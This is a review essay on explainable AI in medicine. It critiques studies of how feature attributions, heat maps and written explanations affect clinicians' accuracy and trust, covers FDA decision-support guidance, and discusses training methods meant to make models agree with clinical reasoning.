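In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) secretly gave clinicians wrong explanations. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and its explanation lists the ten most important reasons and how much each raised or lowered the dose. Eight clinicians took part, four with one to three years' experience and four with a few years more.

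For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation without changing the recommended dose. Suppose the original explanation listed high blood glucose as adding 2 units and weak kidneys as subtracting 1. The shuffled version might list weak kidneys as adding 2 units and high glucose as subtracting 1. Experts checked that no item in the shuffled lists could make sense, even for a rare patient. The clinicians did not know that the explanations had been shuffled.

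He and colleagues scored the effect on each decision by combining the change in the dose's accuracy with the change in the clinician's confidence. They report that the benefit of explanations was "weakened and even reversed" when the explanations were faulty, and that less experienced clinicians were particularly vulnerable. The paper's text doesn't give the size of this effect or a significance test, and the result is based on at most 80 decisions.

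The combined score also makes it hard to tell whether the clinicians noticed the mistakes. A junior doctor might believe the shuffled reasons and move to a worse dose. Another might see that the reasons were nonsense, keep the right dose and feel less sure of it. Both would lower the score, although only the second noticed the mistakes. Reporting dose and confidence separately would help, as would asking the clinicians afterwards whether any explanation had seemed wrong.

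The experts would have rejected any shuffled explanation that looked medically sensible, even though it would have been just as wrong about the model. Their check made the shuffled explanations easier to spot than many real mistakes would be, so the experiment shows at most how clinicians react to explanations that make no medical sense. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the model would probably affect clinicians much as a faithful one does, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

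The chest X-ray study had no planted errors, but some correct suggestions came with poorly rated explanations. In one case, the model correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid that has entered the lungs), but its explanations were poor, and participants did worse than with no explanation. When the suggestion was correct but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone. This was because they tended to agree with the text regardless of its quality, which helped when the suggestion was right but did harm when it was wrong.

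An explanation that clinicians rate poorly can lower their accuracy even when it correctly shows what the model relied on. If a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, a faithful heat map would highlight the drain, and radiologists would rate it poorly. A doctor might then distrust the model and reject a correct diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues would count that as harm, although the distrust was justified. They distinguish the clinical correctness of an explanation from its faithfulness to the model, but they measured only clinical correctness.

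### Explanation or no explanation

Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help, because explanations raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They helped when right suggestions had highly rated explanations and wrong suggestions had poorly rated ones. In those cases, text and a heat map together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation, though the paper also reports 4.3 points for what seems to be the same comparison. When the pairing was reversed, a heat map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

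The overall effect in a hospital would depend on how often correct suggestions come with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. Kayser and colleagues chose cases to cover the full range of explanation ratings, so the mix in their study partly reflects that choice. Wrong suggestions did tend to have worse explanations, which is encouraging. But a doctor looking at one X-ray does not know whether the suggestion is correct or whether the explanation is good.

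In two smaller studies, clinicians worked first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, then with the prediction and an explanation. One, by He and colleagues, used 40 insulin cases and measured how far each clinician's dose was from the dose three specialists had agreed on. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The explanations highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data.

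| Average result | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in insulin dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence in dose (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |
| Error in fetal age (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence in age (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The explanation did not significantly improve accuracy over the prediction alone in either study. Still, He and colleagues suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, because the clinicians' error was significantly lower than without AI only when they had the explanation. But the recommended dose reduced the error by 0.13 units, and the explanation reduced it by a similar amount, a further 0.12. The clinicians also went through the stages in a fixed order, at least a week apart, so they were judging the same patients for the third time when they saw the explanations. Practice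 could account for part of the improvement, and the fetal age study has the same weakness.

In the fetal age study, six participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The average improvement was 1.4 days. Nicolson and colleagues tested this change for significance as if different people had taken part in each stage, which can miss a real effect. Comparing each participant with themselves gives a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the effect is still far from significant.

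They also measured how far the model's advice moved each estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{model's estimate}}$$

The weight of advice measures how far a sonographer moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. If they first estimate 200 days, the model predicts 220 and they change their answer to 213, they have moved 13 of the 20 days, so the weight is 0.65. A weight of 0 means they ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its answer. The average weight was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

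Relying more on a model only helps when the model is more accurate than the person. Nicolson and colleagues therefore counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. By this standard, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that was not significant either.

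The model's error was only 9.4 days, so copying it more would have tended to improve participants' accuracy. After the explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The second participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The explanations may have changed how much these two trusted a good model without helping either recognise its mistakes. The task was also unfamiliar to the sonographers, who normally estimate fetal age from measurements instead of judging the image by eye.

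A positive result can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was always correct, so accuracy would rise if explanations simply persuaded people to accept more of it. The researchers recognise this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

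### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Some of the most favourable results come from studies that did not measure accuracy. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the tool's display for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that the values helped them understand how the algorithm had reached its result, and all 30 preferred the display with SHAP.

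These figures are good evidence that clinicians can read a SHAP chart, but not that the chart helped anyone diagnose sepsis or that clinicians actually understood the algorithm better. If the researchers had secretly shuffled the scores, clinicians could still have picked out the longest bar and reported that they understood the algorithm better.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing advice in one of three forms: the result only, the result with SHAP, or a version with a written clinical explanation. They accepted more advice with the clinical explanation than with either of the other two forms. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability correlated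 with acceptance.

The acceptance rate measures behaviour, so it is more informative than a preference. But accepting advice is only a benefit if the advice is right. Suppose a written explanation leads doctors to accept 15 more recommendations out of every 100. If 12 of these are right and three are wrong, patients probably benefit, unless the three mistakes are much more serious. If only five are right, the explanation has made care worse, even though the acceptance rate is the same.

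Participants in the chest X-ray study ranked the four kinds of help from 1 (best) to 4. Text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text with a heat map (2.05), no explanation (2.98), and heat maps alone (3.11). On average, participants also thought the model was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although it was the same model. Yet they accepted the most wrong suggestions when given text alone. The combination of text and heat map was the most useful when the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion.

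The dermatology results for physicians show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Only heat maps and written explanations significantly raised their confidence, by about 3 points each. Their accuracy rose most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, and least with a written explanation, by 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation. The preprint's result is less definite, because the 95% confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better with a written explanation.

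Written explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful even if accuracy does not improve, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a dermatologist. For people without medical training, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong.

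The fetal age study is an exception to the general pattern. Participants who said they found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose accuracy improved (correlation 0.74). This suggests that they could tell whether the explanations were helping them, but ten people are too few to be confident. Participants' age, experience and previous opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of prescribing that found no correlation between how useful doctors considered explanations and how much the explanations influenced them.

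The explanations did not make participants trust the model more either. Average agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, although this could be chance. Some comments suggest that the explanations did not match how sonographers read an image. One participant complained that the highlighted areas often "bore no relationship to the test image". Cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP much better, partly because it listed what they already expected. Clinicians may therefore judge an explanation more by whether it looks familiar than by whether it improves decisions.

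Ud Din and colleagues' review of medical imaging similarly found that feature attributions were often associated with better opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear.

### Can clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation?

In the United States, whether explanations help clinicians think for themselves is also a regulatory question. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that developers intend it to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is final but not legally binding.

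The FDA (2026) recommends that, to meet the independent-review criterion, developers tell clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it needs and, in plain language, how it works. Developers should also describe the data behind it and its performance in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information, including any missing or unexpected values, and the FDA considers it helpful to show how the logic was applied. Feature attributions could provide part of this information, but the FDA does not specifically recommend them.

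The FDA does not think clinicians can independently review a recommendation when a decision is urgent. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and expects this bias to be worse when there is no time to consider other information. A warning of imminent cardiac arrest would therefore not qualify for the exemption, however good its explanation. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the previous guidance had a similar limit under a different criterion, and the FDA has still not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

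The experiments support the FDA's concern about automation bias, but suggest that having more time may not be enough to prevent it. Participants in the chest X-ray study faced no emergency. They spent about 43 seconds on each X-ray with a written explanation of the suggestion and 36 seconds on each one without, and they used the extra time to read the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, a highly rated explanation made them more likely to accept it. Showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation can therefore increase their reliance on it, which is the opposite of the criterion's purpose.

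These results do not directly test the exemption. Software that analyses X-rays, skin photographs or ultrasound images is a medical device regardless of what it explains, because another of the four criteria excludes software that analyses medical images. The insulin model might not qualify either, since it recommends a specific dose and the FDA generally expects exempt software to offer options. The experiments also tested explanations of individual predictions, not all the information that the FDA recommends. A doctor who knew that a model was right only 70% of the time might be more cautious about a fluent explanation.

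Written explanations are likely to become more common as developers build language models into medical products. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies in a separate consultation on generative AI in medical devices.

According to the guidance, developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their software meets the independent-review criterion. Much depends on what such a test measures. The SHAP display for the sepsis tool would do very well on a test of whether clinicians could read the chart and felt that they understood the algorithm. A more demanding test would include some wrong recommendations and compare how often clinicians reject them with and without the explanation. It should also include correct recommendations, because otherwise clinicians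 could pass by rejecting everything.

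## Can models or explanations be changed to agree better with clinicians?

When a model's explanations look wrong to clinicians, developers can change the model or change only how they explain it. Retraining can make the model rely on the signs that clinicians use. Changing only the explanation can make it look just as plausible, but the model still relies on whatever it used before.

Suppose a pneumothorax model mostly detects chest drains. Its developers could retrain it on films in which the drain and the disease do not go together, or they could switch to an explanation method whose map happens to cover the trapped air. Replacing parts of the image would show the difference:

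| | Fall in predicted risk when the air is replaced | Fall when the drain is replaced | What the heat map highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 points | 40 points | Drain |
| Retrained model | 35 points | 5 points | Air |
| Original model, new map | 5 points | 40 points | Air |

A radiologist would see the same map whether the model or only the explanation had changed. To show that retraining worked, researchers need to test both the old and new models with the clinical sign ablated, ideally alongside a control region like the one Han and Kim used for the left ventricle. The sign adjustment for ECG maps moved relevance onto the ST segment in the explanation but left the network unchanged.

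### Constraining the direction of an effect

Doctors expect a man's chance of surviving prostate cancer to fall, or at least not to rise, as the cancer's stage increases. A model fitted to patient records without constraints may not follow this pattern, because patients at one stage may have done unusually well by chance.

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* describes a way to prevent this, using the records of 85,432 American patients treated with surgery or radiation. The model predicts whether each patient will be alive ten years later. Five clinicians answered a survey on how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers used the majority answers and further discussion with a clinical colleague to choose nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival. These included age,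 tumour stage and PSA, a blood marker of prostate cancer.

The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits patients into two groups, such as those below and above a certain stage, and gives each group a value to add to the survival score. Under the constraint, the training software rejects any split that would give the higher-stage group the higher value. It also prevents later splits from raising the higher-stage group's values above the midpoint between the original two values, or lowering the lower-stage group's values below it. As a result, each tree's output, and therefore the total, never increases as the stage rises.

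The constraints did not reduce accuracy. When trained on 68,345 patients, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an area under the curve of 0.77. When trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model was more accurate. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, the model did significantly worse at every training set size they tried, so the data broadly support the clinicians' expectations. But one wrong constraint among the nine might reduce accuracy too little to notice.

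Six clinicians then compared the two kinds of model on 216 patients, with each clinician reviewing 36. For each patient, they saw a SHAP bar chart of each model's top five features and chose the chart that showed the better prediction. They did not know how the models differed. The researchers used models trained on only 400 patients and picked pairs whose SHAP values were unusually far apart, which should have made the differences easier to see.

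The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the distance between the two models' SHAP values was larger. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the values. For example, if two features score −6 and 2 in one model and −4 and 1 in the other, the distance is 2 + 1 = 3. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds of choosing the constrained model by about 1.34 (*p* = 0.031), enough to raise a 48% chance to about 55%. The paper describes this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart, which seems too strong given the overall result.

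A SHAP chart may be the wrong tool for this task. Suppose an unconstrained model predicts average survival of 80% at stage 1, 65% at stage 2 and 70% at stage 3, and the average over all patients is 75%. For a patient at stage 3, the chart shows stage lowering the chance of survival, as a doctor would expect. But the model mistakenly predicts lower survival at stage 2 than at stage 3, which a chart for a single patient cannot show.

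A curve of predicted survival against stage would show it immediately, and the researchers used such curves to check the models. They set every patient's stage to the same value, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each stage. Changing the model's input this way gives direct evidence of how the model behaves. However, it can create patients who could not exist, because a change in tumour stage would often change the overall stage group, which is a separate input.

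The constraint also controls only the direction of an effect, so a model that ignored PSA would satisfy the PSA constraint. The researchers did not remove features from the two models and compare the effects, so we don't know whether the constrained model relies on the nine clinical features more than the unconstrained one does.

### Training with radiologists' gaze

Developers can train an image model with recordings of where radiologists look. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), for example, used recordings of five radiologists and three residents who had read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each. The software drew a disc around each point where the eye rested, faded the image towards the edge of the disc and blacked out the rest. The researchers trained a network to grade lung disease from these masked X-rays. They then froze most of the network and trained its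 last layers on the original X-rays, so the finished model needs no gaze data.

On 2,897 other X-rays, networks trained on the gaze of three or more readers scored 5.3 to 7.5 points higher than networks trained without gaze on F1, a score lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. Training on one reader's gaze gave no significant improvement, perhaps because the resulting mask kept only about a fifth of the X-ray and could hide signs of disease.

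These gains may not come from the gaze. The researchers trained only the last layers of the comparison networks, but gave the gaze networks an extra round of training on all layers. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the gaze from that of the extra training. Lee and colleagues found that radiologists' gaze concentrates on the middle of the film, so the masks may have helped mainly by hiding the edges, where a network can find shortcuts. Masks made from gaze on a different patient's film would have been a useful control. Kittisut and colleagues also did not compare the networks' saliency maps with gaze or use ablation to test what the networks relied on.

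One reader's habits may also be a poor guide. The radiologist whose gaze improved F1 the most on the original hospital's films ranked last of the eight on both outside collections.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, add a penalty during training instead of hiding part of the image. Their model, CoGaze, learned from 240,422 chest X-rays, of which only 1,711 came with gaze recordings and the radiologist's spoken description. For those films, training works as follows:

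1. The software divides the film into patches and calculates how the radiologist's gaze was spread over them during each spoken sentence. It keeps the strongest quarter of this map and rescales it to add up to 1.
2. The network scores how well each patch matches the sentence, and the software rescales these scores to add up to 1 as well.
3. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.
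4. The network's weights change to reduce the penalty, along with two others for matching films to the wrong reports and for misclassifying diseases.

Suppose a radiologist says there is fluid at the left lung base and looks there for 80% of the sentence. If the network assigns 30% of the match to that area, the penalty is 0.19. If it assigns 70%, the penalty falls to 0.01.

Adding the gaze penalty to report matching raised the F1 score for findings in CoGaze's written reports from 0.507 to 0.522. Adding the disease penalty as well raised it to 0.525. The paper does not test report matching with the disease penalty but without the gaze penalty, so it is unclear how much gaze contributes to the final model.

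The evidence on localisation is weaker. The paper shows a few heat maps that look sharper and closer to the lesion after gaze training, but reports no overlap scores for them. CoGaze outlined pneumonia slightly better than an earlier gaze-trained model (Dice score 80.2% versus 79.7%), but this was after further training on outlined lesions, so it does not show what the model relies on for a diagnosis.

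The paper also does not test faithfulness. Its ablation study removes parts of the training procedure, not parts of the X-ray. The gaze penalty affects how the network matches sentences to patches, but a classifier added later could still base its diagnosis on any patch.

### When training mostly improves the map

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, looked more closely at what this kind of training changes. Instead of gaze data, they used boxes that radiologists had drawn around lesions. A small extra layer called a gate gives each region of the image a weight, and training raises the weights inside the box and lowers them outside it. The network multiplies its features by these weights before it classifies the image.

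On chest X-rays with pneumonia, the share of Grad-CAM's relevance inside the boxes rose from 19% to 38%, while the area under the curve hardly changed (0.985 to 0.988). Training the heat map directly to match the boxes raised the share to 57%.

Liang and colleagues tested what the networks relied on by adding noise and blurring to either the bird or the background in photographs of birds.

| | Ordinary network | Network trained with boxes |
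|---|---|---|
| Localisation score (maximum 1) | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy with the background corrupted | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy with the bird corrupted | 4.8% | 2.1% |

Box training made the network slightly more dependent on the bird. But the ordinary network already depended on it almost entirely, so a better map of what the network used probably accounts for much of the improvement in localisation.

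For one transformer, the localisation score rose from 0.28 to 0.90, but this was largely because the map was displaying the gate. When the researchers recalculated the map without the part of the gradient that passes through the gate, the score fell to 0.26, although the predictions were identical. In the pneumonia network, 94% of the improvement survived the same check, which suggests that its map was not mainly displaying the gate. But the researchers did not corrupt the lesions in the X-rays, so it is still unknown whether that network relies on them more than before. They also report a case in which a network had a concentrated map but still used a background shortcut.

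Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, add an explanation penalty to training and analyse what they call "spatial faithfulness". The measures they introduce, annotation coverage and saliency precision, assess plausibility, meaning how well the map fits the region that clinicians marked. A map can fit that region better without being more faithful to the model.

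### Colouring the ECG

*Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* tested a change to the recording itself. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and an interval that is too long for the patient's heart rate can lead to a dangerous rhythm. Doctors can check it against a nomogram, a chart showing which intervals are risky at each heart rate. The researchers coloured the area under the QT interval, using warmer colours the closer the interval was to the chart's limit.

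They trained two identical networks on single heartbeats from 22 healthy volunteers in a drug trial, one with coloured images and the other with plain ones. They then tested both on 873 people with epilepsy, 17 of whom were at risk. These are some of the results, with Integrated Gradients as the explanation method:

| | Coloured | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| At-risk heartbeats detected | 68% | 18% |
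| Localisation in the QT region | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Stability under small changes to the image | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.01 |

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the colours come from the same chart that defines which heartbeats are at risk. The researchers acknowledge that the coloured image therefore contains a strong hint about the answer.

Localisation improved for seven of the eight explanation methods at the first visit and for all eight at a follow-up visit. But the region that counts as correct is roughly the region the researchers coloured in. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that attribution methods may favour whatever stands out visually, whether or not it is informative. A block of colour stands out on a white background, so the colouring itself may explain some of the improvement.

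To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered the regions each map ranked as important and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. The plain network had already given most at-risk heartbeats a low risk, so its predictions had little room to fall. Among the 20 heartbeats that both networks classified correctly, colouring no longer improved faithfulness, and the plain network scored better for three methods, including Integrated Gradients. Colouring still improved localisation and stability for six of seven methods. It therefore seems to make the maps more plausible and more stable, but not more faithful.

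This test measures how well each map describes its own network, not whether the coloured network relies on the shape of the heartbeat more than the plain one does. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with arbitrary colours. Another test would be to give a normal heartbeat the colours of a risky one and see whether the predicted risk jumps, which would mean the network relies on the colours more than on the heartbeat.

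### From words to symptoms

Psychiatrists think about a patient in terms of symptoms, but SHAP explains a text model by scoring individual words. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts these word scores into symptom scores. Its system uses interview transcripts to predict whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. It divides each interview into 15 symptom areas, such as suspiciousness or ideas of guilt, and a language model summarises each part. A classifier then labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority label is the prediction for the whole interview.

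SHAP scores the words in the summaries, and the software averages the scores into one bar per symptom. It can also pick out the most influential sentence, or have a second language model write a short account with a quotation from the patient. The researchers asked 28 clinical experts how interpretable each format was. Only five rated how well the formats matched how they themselves understand symptoms.

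| Format | Interpretability, 28 experts (1 to 5) | Match with own reasoning, 5 experts (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 | 2.0 |
| Highlighted words | 2.50 | 2.4 |
| Bars for symptoms | 3.71 | 4.2 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 | 5.4 |
| Symptom bars with a written account | 4.32 | 6.0 |

The preference is clear, even with so few raters, but it is about how the explanation is displayed. Averaging can also hide which words the classifier used. If "constantly" and "dwelling" add 0.3 and 0.2 to the score for guilt and "denies" subtracts 0.5, the average is zero, so the bar for guilt is zero even though all three words affected the score.

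The majority vote creates a bigger problem because each summary counts as one vote, however long its bar is. If nine of the 15 summaries get the high-risk label, the symptom at the top of the chart may have had no more influence on the final result than the one in ninth place. Fong and colleagues do not report removing one symptom's summary at a time and recounting the votes, which would test this.

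CHiRPE changed the model as well as the display. Dividing the interview by symptom raised one classifier's accuracy from 84% to 92%. The paper's ablations removed this step or the summaries, so they show that the steps help, but not which symptoms the classifier relies on. Because of the summaries, SHAP may highlight words the patient never said. One expert was unsure whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. An automatic check also found that 6.8% of the statements in the written accounts contradicted the source.

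### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent clinical explanation of a prediction without being given any information about how the prediction was made. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a decision-tree model predicted hospital deaths from data on patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. The researchers gave a small language model the patient's data and the predicted risk, but not the SHAP values, and asked it to explain the prediction.

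They then compared the factors in each explanation with the three features that had the largest SHAP values for that patient. The score is the Jaccard overlap, which is IoU applied to lists. If the language model's explanation includes lactate, creatinine and heart rate, and the features with the largest SHAP values are age, oxygen saturation and lactate, the lists share one of five distinct features, so the score is 0.2.

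The average overlap was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared no features with SHAP. Only 14 patients had both an explanation and SHAP values, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.075 to 0.279. Picking three features at random from the roughly 16 the paper lists would give an average of about 0.12. The language model may therefore have done little better than chance at identifying which features were important according to SHAP.

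Zhu and colleagues also had the same language model work in four steps: interpret the data, apply clinical guidelines, consider possible causes and write the explanation. The score for using guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, while the overlap with SHAP fell to 0.077. The explanations became more like good medical reasoning about the patient but, if anything, explained the prediction less well. All these scores came from automated methods, and no clinicians rated the explanations.

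A low overlap with SHAP does not prove that an explanation is wrong about the model, because SHAP can be wrong too. Putting the SHAP values in the prompt would probably raise the overlap, but the explanation would then be at most as faithful to the model as SHAP is. The researchers did not use ablation, although it would have been simple here. They could have replaced the features that each explanation named with typical values, rerun the mortality model, and checked whether the predicted risk changed more than when they replaced features the explanation left out.
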